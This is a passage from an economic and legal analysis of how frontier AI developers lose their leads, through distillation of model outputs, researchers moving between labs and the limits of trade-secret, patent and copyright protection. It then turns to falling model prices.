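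People with inside knowledge also disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese developers. Reuters reporters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents for an investigation that NDTV published as *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*. A US official told them that the US government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was only one factor, along with engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

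The second view seems more likely. Toner, a former OpenAI board member who runs a Georgetown University research centre, thought distillation was probably not the primary factor, though public information couldn't settle the question. Beren (2026) argues in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* that frontier outputs are an excellent way to start teaching a model to reason, but that losing them wouldn't slow Chinese labs very much. R1's history fits this, since DeepSeek developed and published a training method that others could repeat without a teacher model.

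Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique when American officials raised it in Chengdu in July, according to NDTV. They said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no firm commitments. After the September advisory, the Chinese embassy in Washington called the American complaints a deliberate attack on China's AI industry.

The technique is standard, and American companies learn from Chinese models too. Thinking Machines, for example, used text from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to begin fine-tuning its Inkling model, according to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*. But Moonshot publishes that model's weights, while Anthropic forbids competitors to train on Claude's outputs without permission. The American complaint is mainly about consent and scale, and the Chinese reply doesn't address either.

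### Defences and what they cost

Hiding a model's reasoning keeps the most useful training data from rivals. It also makes the product worse for some customers, such as the developer Simon Willison, who objected that he could no longer see how o1 had handled a complicated prompt (Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*). Hiding o1's reasoning gave OpenAI little extra time, since R1 matched o1 within months and showed its reasoning to everyone.

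Developers can also check who their customers are and watch for suspicious use. Anthropic has tightened verification for educational accounts, security researchers and start-ups. But any such system will also flag honest customers, and distillers are rare. Suppose 1,000 of a developer's million accounts belong to distillers, and a detector catches 95% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of everyone else. It would catch 950 distillers and flag 9,990 honest customers.

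The cost to the developer depends on how it treats the customers it suspects. An extra identity check would annoy those 9,990 customers, but they would probably stay. The US agencies also recommend giving suspected distillers shallower reasoning or quietly switching them to a weaker model, according to Help Net Security. An honest customer treated this way might conclude that the model was bad and move to a rival.

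Developers could detect more if they shared more information. Toner said that they already share some, but that their lawyers advise them to limit it for fear of antitrust liability.

Contract terms that ban using a model's outputs to build a competitor are hard to enforce against a company in China. The US Treasury Secretary has threatened sanctions, and American developers could in principle sue, though a court would have to decide under trade-secret law whether distillation is unlawful copying or legitimate reverse engineering. Developers also lose business because of the terms. A Western lab that would pay for Claude's or GPT's answers as training data can't lawfully use them to build a competing model, so it learns from a Chinese open model instead, as Thinking Machines did.

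Enforcement also requires proof of copying, and *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) presents a test for whether one model learned from another. The test was right in 26 of 28 cases involving new models distilled from R1. In a separate experiment with teacher models it hadn't been calibrated on, its accuracy was 60.5%. A developer might therefore struggle to prove that a rival had copied its newest model.

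Delaying a model's release keeps all its outputs from rivals for a while, but it may not lengthen the time in which the developer can charge a premium. If a rival can catch up through its own research, waiting shortens that time. Suppose instead that the rival needs the outputs and takes four months to catch up once it has them. The developer then gets four months without an equal competitor whether it releases the model in June or in August, but releasing in August delays the revenue.

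Selling first to a small group of trusted customers would bring in some revenue without exposing the model to everyone. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that delayed or restricted releases would only temporarily set back the labs that rely on distillation. Independent labs would suffer most, because large technology companies have plenty of their own data.

Rivals blocked from using American models could now train on the outputs of good open-weight models instead, which may be easier to distil because developers can modify them (Lambert, in *How distillation is used today*). Open-weight models are typically a few months behind the best closed models, so a rival that relies on them starts at a disadvantage.

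### A student needs a teacher

Gudibande and colleagues argued that the teacher's ability is roughly an upper limit on what imitation can achieve, and every student in DeepSeek's table scored below R1. The limit isn't strict, because a developer can keep only the teacher's correct solutions and train a student on those. R1 solved 79.8% of AIME problems in a single attempt, but 90% at least once in 64 attempts. A developer could also combine several teachers, or add reinforcement learning, which DeepSeek expected to improve its students substantially.

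Still, copying a leader is a poor way to overtake it. In the earlier model of a leader and a follower, copying shrinks the gap, but the follower needs its own discoveries to get ahead, which it might fund with the money it saved by copying. According to NDTV, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, who had trained an Alibaba model on translated answers from o1, warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers dependent on other companies' breakthroughs.

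A rival that only catches up can hurt the leader's profits almost as much as one that overtakes it, and a rival that copied has lower training costs to recover. Even if copiers can't overtake the leader, they may catch up before it has recovered the cost of getting ahead.

Outputs are mainly a source of training data, and rivals can learn little from them about how a developer designed its model, which experiments failed or how it serves customers cheaply. Toner told the senators that some of those secrets would fit in a sentence or two, and researchers often take them to other companies when they change jobs.

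## Researchers who change employers

A researcher who leaves a frontier developer has to leave its chips, code and data behind. But they still remember what they learned there, and a rival that hires them can benefit from that knowledge in their first week.

Much of this is know-how, practical skill that is hard to write down, such as recognising early that a training run is going wrong. In *The TEA Set* (1974), the sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories trying to build a new kind of laser. None managed this from published descriptions alone, and all those that succeeded had been in contact with people who had already built one.

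Researchers also remember what failed, which developers rarely publish. Suppose ten methods look promising, only one works, and each takes three weeks of scarce computing time to test. A rival that tries them in random order will need 5.5 tests on average, or about four months. If it hires someone who knows that five of them fail, the average falls to three tests, or nine weeks. The new hire can pass on this knowledge without copying any documents, and may only need to look doubtful when a colleague proposes one of the five.

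A researcher's judgement about which experiments to run may be worth even more, because labs don't have enough chips to test every idea. The researcher can also apply it to problems the old employer never worked on. It is much harder to sue over than a stolen file, because a person's skill is hard to separate from a former employer's secrets.

### How often people move

The best-known retention figures come from the venture capital firm SignalFire (2025), which used public LinkedIn profiles to measure how many new employees were still at each company two years later. These employees joined between 2021 and early 2023, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*. In *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, Nolan (2026) reports newer data from the research company Zeki, which also used public information to track 20,900 researchers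 and engineers at ten companies.

| Developer | Still there after two years (SignalFire) | Hires per departure (Zeki) | Annual growth in research and engineering staff (Zeki) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 in 2025 | 152% |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | About 2 in the third quarter of 2026 | 27% |
| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 in 2025 | 97% |
| Meta | 64% | 3 in 2025 | Not reported |

SignalFire's figures include employees who aren't researchers, and Meta's covers the whole company. A two-year retention rate of 80% means that about 11% of new employees leave each year, and 67% means about 18%. SignalFire (2026) estimated attrition of about 9% among engineers at a dozen large technology companies. That estimate includes long-serving staff, who usually leave less often than new ones, so frontier developers probably don't lose people unusually fast.

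Zeki's ratio of hires to departures depends heavily on growth. A company that loses 100 people has a ratio of 22 if it hires 2,200 and 2 if it hires 200, although the same number of people have left with what they know. Combining the ratios with the growth rates gives a rough estimate that Anthropic would lose about 7% of its starting research and engineering staff in a year, and OpenAI about 21%.

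Many of the people who leave go to direct competitors. Of those who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25% joined Anthropic, 21% Meta and 14% OpenAI. SignalFire found that engineers were eight times more likely to move from OpenAI to Anthropic than the reverse, and for DeepMind and Anthropic the ratio was nearly 11 to 1. These ratios don't show how many people moved. The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter for programmers, puts Google and Meta at the top of its list of Anthropic's main sources of recruits, and OpenAI isn't on the list.

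The leading developer can also gain when researchers change employers. If most researchers want to work there, some will leave followers to join it and bring knowledge with them. The earlier model of a leader and a follower left this out, because it assumed that knowledge flows from the leader to the follower.

### One pool of researchers

Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* describes frontier AI companies as competing for customers while hiring from the same small group of people. In June 2026, two researchers left Google within a day of each other. Noam Shazeer, who helped lead work on Gemini, went to OpenAI, and the Nobel laureate John Jumper went to Anthropic. Soon afterwards, Lilian Weng left Thinking Machines, which she had co-founded, reportedly to return to OpenAI and work on recursive self-improvement.

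Meta made the most expensive attempt to reach the frontier by hiring. In the summer of 2025, after a lukewarm response to its Llama 4 model, it reportedly offered top researchers as much as $300 million over four years (Fortune, 2025). At least ten of these offers went to people at OpenAI and included shares that vested (became the employee's to keep) immediately (The Decoder, 2025). After four senior researchers accepted jobs at Meta, OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, told staff it felt "as if someone has broken into our home and stolen something", Quartz reported. *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* reports that Meta also hired Jason Wei and Hyung Won Chung, who had worked on OpenAI's reasoning models.

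Meta's hiring has had unimpressive results so far. Two of the recruits returned to OpenAI in less than a month, according to The Decoder (2025), and no Meta model was among the leaders identified earlier for August 2025 to November 2026. Meta may still have caught up faster than it would have without the recruits. But if researchers' knowledge were enough to take the lead, Meta should have come closer.

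Former employees also start competitors. Former OpenAI researchers founded Anthropic, the most successful example, in 2021. David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on the Go-playing program AlphaGo, left to start Ineffable Intelligence, which raised $1.1 billion in its first funding round. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left with three colleagues in August 2026 to found Discovery Loop.

These start-ups also have trouble keeping people. By April 2026, five of Thinking Machines' original group had gone to Meta, three to OpenAI and one to xAI (The Next Web, 2026), although the company had raised $2 billion the previous July. One reason may be that Google and Meta offer shares that researchers can sometimes sell within months, while a start-up's shares may never be worth anything (Fortune, 2026). Some of the founders' knowledge therefore ends up at a few rich companies.

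### Why Californian employers can't forbid it

In many places, an employer can ask staff to sign a non-compete agreement, which bars them from working for a competitor for a period after they leave. California has refused to enforce almost all such agreements since 1872, and since 2024 its law has also covered agreements that people signed in other states. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters in California.

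The legal scholar Ronald Gilson argued in *The Legal Infrastructure of High Technology Industrial Districts* (1999) that California's refusal to enforce non-competes helped Silicon Valley overtake Route 128, the technology district around Boston. Massachusetts enforced them, so engineers there had more reason to stay put or move to another industry. In Gilson's account, each company would like to hire its rivals' engineers while keeping its own, but if they all bind their staff, knowledge stops spreading and the whole district falls behind. California's old rule happened to solve this problem by taking the choice away from employers. Antitrust law generally forbids them to get around the rule by agreeing not to recruit from one another.

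If Gilson is right, the rule speeds up the industry's progress while making it harder for any one company to keep an advantage. But Silicon Valley and Boston differed in many ways besides their law, so comparing them can't show how much the law mattered.

Bruce Fallick, Charles Fleischman and James Rebitzer measured how often people changed employers in *Job-Hopping in Silicon Valley* (2006), using monthly US government surveys from 1994 to 2001. College-educated men in Silicon Valley's computer industry did so about 40% more often than the sample average. Computer workers elsewhere in California had a similar rate, which suggests that the cause was something statewide, such as California's law on non-compete agreements, and not just Silicon Valley's culture. But outside the computer industry, Californians changed employers no more often than other Americans, so the law seems to permit job-hopping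 but not to cause it on its own.

Better evidence of cause and effect comes from Michigan, which banned non-competes until 1985. That year legislators replaced an old antitrust statute and, apparently without meaning to, repealed the ban along with it. In *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment* (2009), Matt Marx, Deborah Strumsky and Lee Fleming used patent records to compare how often inventors changed employers in Michigan and in states that still didn't enforce non-competes, before and after the repeal. Mobility fell by about 8% in Michigan relative to the other states, and by roughly twice as much for inventors who specialised in a narrow field. Because the study relies on patents, it misses moves by inventors who patented nothing at their new company.

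AI researchers are specialists whom many employers in their industry want to hire, so the direction of both results probably holds for them. The size of the effect is less certain, because Michigan's inventors weren't getting $100 million offers. If the size were similar, enforceable non-competes would prevent only a minority of moves.

Non-competes could still protect profits considerably by delaying the job moves they don't prevent. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that DeepMind had bound some staff in Britain to non-competes of up to a year, during which it kept paying them. None of the leads identified earlier clearly lasted close to a year. After waiting a year, a researcher could still bring skill and judgement to a rival, but many of the secrets they knew would be out of date. The studies of California and Michigan count job moves, so they don't measure the benefit of delay.

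### The employees' share of the profit

Even a developer that keeps its researchers may have to pay them much of the profit they add. Suppose a researcher adds $30 million a year to their employer's profit, before their pay, and would add $25 million to a rival's. The rival can offer up to $25 million, so the employer has to pay about that much and keeps about $5 million. A developer's margin on a better model is similarly limited to the model's extra value over a rival's.

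Very large offers can make sense on this basis. By the earlier estimate, GPT-5 earned a gross profit of about $500 million a month, or $115 million a week. If one hire let a rival catch up a few weeks sooner, a developer with a product like that could lose a lot of money, though less than $115 million a week because some customers would stay.

When Anthropic listed on the stock market in November 2026, its employees' equity was worth about $232 billion at the offer price of $83 a share, or $44 million for each of 5,300 employees. CNBC calculated these figures from the company's filings, according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Makes Most of Its Workers Millionaires*. The total includes options on 1.77 billion shares and stock awards of another 1.03 billion, all multiplied by $83, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Is Just Five Years Old*.

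That total is before tax and includes awards that employees haven't earned yet. Subtracting the average of $2.91 a share that they must pay to use their options would reduce it by only about $5 billion. But the total also leaves out shares that people already own. The seven founders alone hold about 1.7 billion shares, mostly outside these schemes, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Those shares were worth about $140 billion at the offer price.

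Anthropic's value at the end of its first day of trading implies about 18 billion shares, counting options and awards. The employees' 2.8 billion shares are therefore between 15 and 16% of the company, and other shareholders' claim on any future profit is smaller by that amount.

But most of this wealth isn't evidence of bargaining power. Options that Anthropic granted through 2023 let employees buy shares at an average of 52 cents, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO to mint thousands of millionaires*. Those employees took a risk on a young company whose value then rose enormously. Administrative staff, whom Meta wasn't trying to hire, also got options.

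The cost of recent awards is a better guide to what Anthropic has to pay now. Its stock-based pay rose from $286 million in the first half of 2025 to $2.2 billion in the first half of 2026, about a quarter of what it spent on computing. Part of the increase came from a much larger workforce. At the end of June, Anthropic had yet to record another $26.8 billion in expenses for existing awards, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus*. It will record most of that, $23.7 billion, over an average of about two years. Spread evenly, that would be about $11 billion a year, while Anthropic's operating profit in its first profitable quarter was less than $1 billion.

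### What keeps people and knowledge in place

The same awards give employees a reason to stay. Most stock awards vest over four years, and anyone who leaves early normally loses the unvested part. Around the time of the listing, the unearned stock awards were worth about $85 billion, and unvested options added at least $46 billion. Andrew Benson, who runs Hill, a marketplace for shares in private companies, said that employees knew what they would be giving up, so very few had left Anthropic (IBTimes UK, *Anthropic IPO Makes 5,100 Staff Millionaires on Paper*).

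That hold is already loosening. By the end of September, employees had vested options with paper gains of about $73 billion. Non-founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day of trading and another 35% after the company reports its 2026 results. Someone with $100 million in cash doesn't need a salary and can help fund their own start-up.

Some people stay because they believe in what their employer is doing. According to OODAloop, Amodei refused to match Meta's offers because he thought it would be unfair to equally talented colleagues whom Meta hadn't approached, and he said people stayed anyway. But a source told Axios that Amodei has since worried that new recruits come for the money. More than four-fifths of Anthropic's current employees joined after 2024, so the 80% retention rate, which describes people who joined by early 2023, may not apply to them.

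Secrecy inside the company does more to keep methods from rivals than good retention does. Suppose 50 people know an important method, and each has a 3% chance of moving to a rival in the next year. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one goes is 78%. If only five people know it, the chance is 14%. But researchers who can't see one another's work will repeat mistakes and miss useful ideas, and they may dislike the restrictions. DeepMind introduced a six-month embargo on some papers to keep its methods from competitors, and Zeki's researchers think the tighter rules made DeepMind less attractive to people who wanted to publish.

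A researcher's knowledge is worth less without the computing power to use it. A method that works on 100,000 chips may be useless to a start-up with 1,000, and some know-how applies only to one developer's software and data. This protects the leading developers from small entrants but does little to protect them from each other.

Automation may eventually make developers less dependent on individual researchers. Claude wrote 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase in September 2026, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. Axios found that some researchers expect their bargaining power to shrink as AI takes over more of the work. If agents run the experiments and record the results, more of a developer's know-how will be in its files and models, and will stay there when researchers leave.

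OpenAI's researchers, though, still credit people with most of the central ideas behind its models. While that remains true, the few people who choose what thousands of agents work on could become more valuable to a rival. Developers might then need fewer researchers but pay as much in total to keep them.

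## What trade-secret law protects

California employers can't stop a researcher from joining a rival, but they can sue over trade secrets the researcher takes along. A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors don't know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Companies sue under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, a similar California law, or both. *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* (Schliep, 2026) reports lawyers' view that AI companies are turning to these suits because they compete fiercely for engineers and have few other legal protections for their technology.

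### What an owner has to prove

Under the federal law, a company that sues has to prove four things:

- It has a specific secret. "Our training methods" is too vague, because the court can't separate the secret from what everyone in the field knows.
- The secret has actual or potential economic value because competitors don't know it and couldn't easily find it out.
- The company took reasonable steps to protect it, such as confidentiality agreements, limits on access and checks on large downloads.
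- The defendant acquired, disclosed or used the secret through improper means, such as theft, bribery or breaking a duty of secrecy. A company that gets a secret second-hand is also liable if it knew, or had reason to know, that someone had obtained it this way.

A claim can fail on any one of these. Mondaq's *Trinidad v. OpenAI* describes a ChatGPT user who said OpenAI had taken "frameworks" she developed with its public AI tool and built them into its products. A federal judge dismissed her claim in January 2026 because she had voluntarily shared the ideas with a company that had no duty to keep them confidential. A researcher who pastes an unpublished method into a rival's consumer chatbot could create the same problem for their employer. The ruling didn't cover business accounts whose terms promise confidentiality.

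Both laws let a rival use a method it discovers independently. They also let a rival buy a product and work out how its maker built it (reverse engineering), although the terms of sale may forbid this. No court has settled whether distillation counts as reverse engineering.

A trade secret gives nobody an exclusive right to an idea. If three labs separately discover the same training method, all three can use it and keep it secret. If one of them publishes it, the other two lose their trade secret as well. Suppose OpenAI trained o1 with much the same method that DeepSeek described in its R1 paper. OpenAI could have sued anyone who stole the method in 2024, but the parts that DeepSeek published in January 2025 would no longer have been a trade secret.

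Employees may also take their general skill and experience to a new job, but the law doesn't clearly separate a researcher's skill from an employer's secrets. Knowing how to diagnose an unstable training run is probably skill, while the exact settings that stabilised one company's largest model could well be a secret.

### Why California rejects "inevitable disclosure"

In many states, an employer can use an argument called inevitable disclosure to keep a former employee out of a similar job at a direct competitor without proving any misuse of its secrets, as the law firm Proskauer explains. The argument is that nobody could do the new job without drawing on those secrets. A lab might make this argument if its head of reinforcement learning took the same job at another lab.

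California's Court of Appeal rejected the argument in *Whyte v. Schlage Lock* in 2002. Douglas Whyte, a vice-president of sales at the lock maker Schlage, had left for its competitor Kwikset. He had handled the Home Depot account, which brought in 38% of Schlage's sales, according to LexPlug's *Whyte v. Schlage Lock Company*. WilmerHale's *Narrowing of Trade Secret Protection under California Law* reports that he also attended key Schlage meetings after accepting the new job but before telling anyone. The court found no evidence that he had improperly used or disclosed anything.

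Whyte had signed a confidentiality agreement but no non-compete. According to *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, an analysis by the law firm Beck Reed Riden, the judges reasoned that accepting inevitable disclosure would in effect turn the confidentiality agreement into a non-compete, which California doesn't allow. An employer in California can still get a court order against a former employee, but it needs evidence of actual or threatened misuse. The federal law similarly bars a judge from restricting someone's new job merely because of what that person knows.

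### Weights, code, recipes and failures

The rules protect some of a developer's assets much better than others.

| Asset | Is it a trade secret? | What a rival may lawfully do | Likely evidence of theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights (the trained parameters) | Yes, unless the developer has published them | Train its own model | Records of a very large file transfer |
| Source code | Yes, apart from any open-source parts | Write its own code for the same job | Download records, identical bugs |
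| Training recipe | The parts that other labs don't know | Discover it, or infer it from products and papers | Copied documents, otherwise very little |
| Knowledge that an approach failed | In principle, yes | Run the same experiment and fail too | Almost none |

Weights are the easiest secret to protect. A rival that trains its own model won't arrive at the same billions of numbers by chance, so possession of a matching file is strong evidence of copying. A training recipe is harder to protect because two good teams could easily arrive at the same one, and a departing researcher can remember the important parts.

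Knowledge of what failed can also qualify as a trade secret. The official commentary on the model law that California adopted gives the example of expensive research proving that a process won't work. But a new hire can steer colleagues away from an approach that failed without leaving a record in any log. It is also hard to see what a judge could order, since a court is unlikely to make a lab repeat experiments that one of its employees knows will fail.

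### xAI's two lawsuits

Xuechen Li was one of the first engineers at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. In the summer of 2025 he accepted a job at OpenAI. xAI sued him on 28 August, alleging that he had stolen trade secrets to take to OpenAI and had quit three days after selling about $7 million of shares. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025) reports that xAI also alleged he had admitted the theft in writing, with a criminal lawyer present. Konduparty (2026) reports that Li has denied wrongdoing. The FBI had searched his home and seized his devices the day before xAI sued.

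Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled within five days. Her *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025) gave Li three business days to hand over his devices and accounts for inspection. It also barred him from working on generative AI at any competitor until xAI confirmed that he no longer had its confidential information. OpenAI withdrew its job offer to Li.

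The order resembles the ban that the court refused in *Whyte*, but xAI had evidence of copied files, and this ban would end once the files were gone. The ruling was also preliminary, so xAI only had to show that it would probably win at trial.

xAI did much worse against OpenAI, which it sued that September. It alleged that eight engineers and executives had left for OpenAI in quick succession, that some had dealt with the same recruiter over the encrypted app Signal, and that they had downloaded xAI material while negotiating their offers. OpenAI denied any role in a theft. Lin dismissed the case on 24 February 2026. Even if everything in the complaint was true, she found, it described what the employees had done before joining OpenAI and not what OpenAI had done.

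xAI asked for six months to investigate. Lin refused, because it should have investigated before suing, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026). On 15 June she dismissed a revised complaint with prejudice, meaning that xAI can't bring the same claims again unless it wins an appeal. It had failed to show that OpenAI induced Li to reveal anything, or that OpenAI's engineers knew he might have done so (South China Morning Post's *US judge dismisses Musk’s xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026)).

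Lin didn't clear the engineers of taking secrets, but part of her reasoning will reassure any lab that hires from a competitor. She held that asking a new hire to talk about past work isn't the same as encouraging theft, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026). A researcher who answers with a specific secret may still break the law, as may a lab that knowingly uses it, but the old employer is unlikely to hear the conversation.

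xAI's early success also hurt its later case. Because Li never started at OpenAI, xAI couldn't plausibly argue that OpenAI had used what he allegedly took.

### Proving that a rival used a secret

A company that can't examine a rival's internal work has to rely on outward evidence that its secrets were taken. In an earlier software case, Autodesk pointed to odd bugs that a competitor's product shared with its own. In *WeRide v. Kun Huang* (2019), a self-driving car company accused its former chief executive and head of hardware technology of using its code to start a competitor. The new company demonstrated advanced driving only ten weeks after the hardware chief left. WeRide's expert said that nobody could have developed this independently so fast, and the judge granted a preliminary injunction.

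This argument from speed would rarely work against a frontier developer. Frontier developers so often match each other within weeks or months that catching up quickly isn't suspicious.

Another obstacle, according to Sarah Tishler, who wrote Beck Reed Riden's analysis, is that tracing a stolen file's effect on a model may be impossible because even the people who build AI models don't fully understand how they work. This is a serious problem for calculating damages, but it matters less for proving use. A lab's code history and internal messages could show that an engineer copied a file into a training system, even if no one can explain what it did to the model. But judges normally let the owner see those records only after it has made a plausible case without them, and xAI failed at that stage.

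### Stolen files in other cases

The closest earlier comparison is *Waymo v. Uber*. Anthony Levandowski, a senior engineer on Google's self-driving cars, downloaded about 14,000 files before he left in January 2016. He founded a start-up that Uber bought that August, and then ran Uber's self-driving programme. Waymo, the company formed from Google's project, got useful evidence when a supplier accidentally copied it on an email showing an Uber circuit board that closely resembled Waymo's.

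Waymo sued Uber in February 2017, and in May Judge William Alsup ordered Uber to return the files and keep Levandowski away from work on lidar, the laser sensors at issue. The companies settled in February 2018, on the fifth day of the trial, so the jury never decided whether Uber had used Waymo's secrets. Uber didn't admit using any, but it gave Waymo shares worth about $245 million and promised not to use Waymo's confidential information. In a separate criminal case, Levandowski pleaded guilty to stealing one file and received an 18-month sentence, but President Trump pardoned him before he served it.

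Waymo had two advantages that xAI lacked. The engineer had gone to work for the defendant, and Waymo had seen some of the resulting hardware.

Prosecutors don't have to prove that a defendant used the secrets, as the case of Linwei Ding shows. Ding, a Google software engineer, uploaded confidential files to a personal account between May 2022 and May 2023. The files covered the chips, networking and software of Google's AI supercomputers, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* Meanwhile, he was talking to a Chinese start-up about a senior job, and in 2023 he founded a company in China. The company promised in one document to "replicate and upgrade" Google's computing platform, Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports. Ding's lawyer told the jury that Ding had never used, transferred or tried to sell the files, and that they weren't trade secrets (Bloomberg Law's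 *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent*).

In January 2026 the jury convicted Ding on seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. Economic espionage requires a link to a foreign government (The Next Web, *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*). In August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out those seven counts for lack of evidence that Ding knew or intended that China's government would benefit, but he let the theft convictions stand. Prosecutors wanted nearly six years in prison (Atkins, 2026, *Feds Want Ex-Google Engineer To Get Over 5 Yrs For AI Theft*). On 1 September Chhabria sentenced him to one day less than a year. Ding was appealing in October, when the State Department sanctioned his business network (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

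OpenAI now faces a stronger case than xAI's. In July 2026 Apple sued OpenAI, its hardware start-up io Products and two former Apple employees, alleging a scheme to extract confidential information about product design, manufacturing and suppliers. At a hearing on 14 October Judge Edward Davila said he was "highly likely" to grant an injunction, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI vows not to use trade secrets allegedly taken from Apple*. OpenAI then promised not to use the alleged secrets while the case continues, and to have experts copy 14 employees' devices as evidence. Davila can enforce the promise, but it is neither a settlement nor a finding that OpenAI did anything wrong.

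OpenAI denies the allegations and objects that Apple has named broad categories of hardware instead of specific secrets (The News International's *OpenAI vs. Apple*). OpenAI has also accused a former employee who returned to Apple of taking more than a hundred confidential files about an unreleased device. Apple says it found no evidence to support OpenAI's claims.

### Why patents and copyright add little

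A patent, unlike a trade secret, would let a developer stop a rival that made the same discovery independently. It lasts up to 20 years from filing. But American courts don't allow patents on abstract ideas, which rules out some AI methods. In *Recentive Analytics v. Fox* (2025), a federal appeals court rejected patents that merely applied ordinary machine learning to a new kind of data. A new way of training models has a better chance. Also in 2025, a US Patent Office panel withdrew an abstract-idea objection to a Google DeepMind training method, although an objection that the method was obvious remained.

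The patent office usually publishes an application after 18 months and often takes longer than that to grant a patent. By then the developer's lead has probably ended, and anyone can read how the method works in the published application. Rivals also train their models in private, so the patent's owner may never find out that they use the method. Google has a patent on the transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models, and its competitors have built their businesses on transformers anyway. Large companies may hesitate to sue each other over such patents because the defendant can usually countersue over a patent of its own.

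Copyright protects source code against copying but doesn't cover the method the code carries out. A rival that learns the method lawfully can write its own version.

Copyright offers even less protection for a model's answers. American law requires a human author, so text that a model writes by itself has no copyright. If a user contributes enough to count as an author, the user would normally hold the rights, and OpenAI's terms already give users ownership of their outputs. A developer that objects to a rival training on its model's answers therefore has to rely mainly on its contract with whoever bought them. The copyright status of weights is unsettled, since an automated process produces them.

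### How much the law slows rivals down

Luke Sernau thought that keeping secrets was hopeless, and the time that lawsuits take gives some support to that view.

| Case | First limit on use of the alleged secrets | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| xAI v. Li | Court order after 5 days | Li denies wrongdoing |
| Waymo v. Uber | Court order after 11 weeks | Settlement after about a year |
| Apple v. OpenAI | Enforceable promise after 3 months | Undecided when OpenAI made its promise |
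| xAI v. OpenAI | None | Dismissal after 9 months |

The table measures time from when the owner sues, which may be long after the theft. Ding made his last upload more than two and a half years before the jury's verdict. A frontier developer's lead has rarely lasted more than about three months, so a court can seldom restore a lost lead. A court can act in time only when the owner catches an employee with copied files, as xAI said it had with Li.

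Slow remedies can still deter theft, because a company that expects to pay later has less reason to steal now. Federal law allows a court to triple the damages for wilful and malicious theft. If a stolen method earned a rival $300 million, the rival might have to pay $900 million, and stealing would lose money on average if the chance of losing in court was more than one in three. If the chance was one in ten, the expected penalty would be only $90 million. Developers' greatest difficulty is therefore proving theft, rather than waiting for a remedy. Copying files leaves records, so the law probably deters it much better than it deters a new hire from explaining a former employer's idea at a whiteboard.

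The known cases are a biased sample. They mostly involve people who left obvious digital traces, and companies are unlikely to sue over leaks they never noticed or couldn't prove. The sample also doesn't include thefts that the law prevented, for example because an engineer decided not to copy a folder or a lab told new hires to bring nothing with them. OpenAI's quick withdrawal of Li's job offer suggests that large companies take the risk seriously.

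In none of these lawsuits did Anthropic, OpenAI or Google sue one of the other two over a training method, although researchers move among all three. Perhaps little of value leaks, or the leaks are too hard to prove. The companies may also tolerate some leakage because they hire from each other. A lab that sued over what a researcher remembered could expect a similar suit about its own recruits, and would find it harder to attract new ones.

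## Prices, switching and customer spending

If model outputs, departing staff and weak legal protection let rivals catch up within months, competition should be pushing prices down. Prices have fallen, but the size of the drop depends on whether one measures the price of an old capability, the newest model or a finished job.

### What has become cheaper

Researchers track the price of a fixed capability by picking a benchmark score and finding the cheapest model that reaches it at each date. Epoch AI reported in March 2025 that these prices were falling 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the task. In *The AI Colander*, the investor Tunguz (2026) reports a fall of about tenfold a year for knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering, citing *The Price of Progress*, a study from the research group MIT FutureTech.

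If prices fall tenfold a year, a capability that sells for $10 today will sell for about $5.60 in three months and $1.50 in ten months, the time GPT-5 needed to break even. Some of this fall comes from lower serving costs rather than thinner margins. The MIT study attributed roughly a threefold fall each year to more efficient algorithms.

The newest models haven't become cheaper in the same way. Claude Fable 5, which took first place in June 2026, cost about $10 per million input tokens, twice as much as Claude Opus 4.7 cost in May. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra arrived in September at twice the price of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to TechCentral.ie's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*. Marshall (2026) reports in *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* that Anthropic priced Fable 5.2 at $8 in November, 20% below the version it replaced. That was still 60% more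 than Opus 4.7 had cost in May.

Most price cuts have been to models below the top tier. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that Anthropic cut the price of Opus by 20% in September, after a fivefold cut by OpenAI in July. According to The Paypers (2026), OpenAI told investors that cutting the prices of its lower-cost models had increased usage and that it might cut prices again. Yeni Şafak also cites a Morningstar series in which the price of processing text fell 97%, from $17 at the end of 2024 to 50 cents in autumn 2026.

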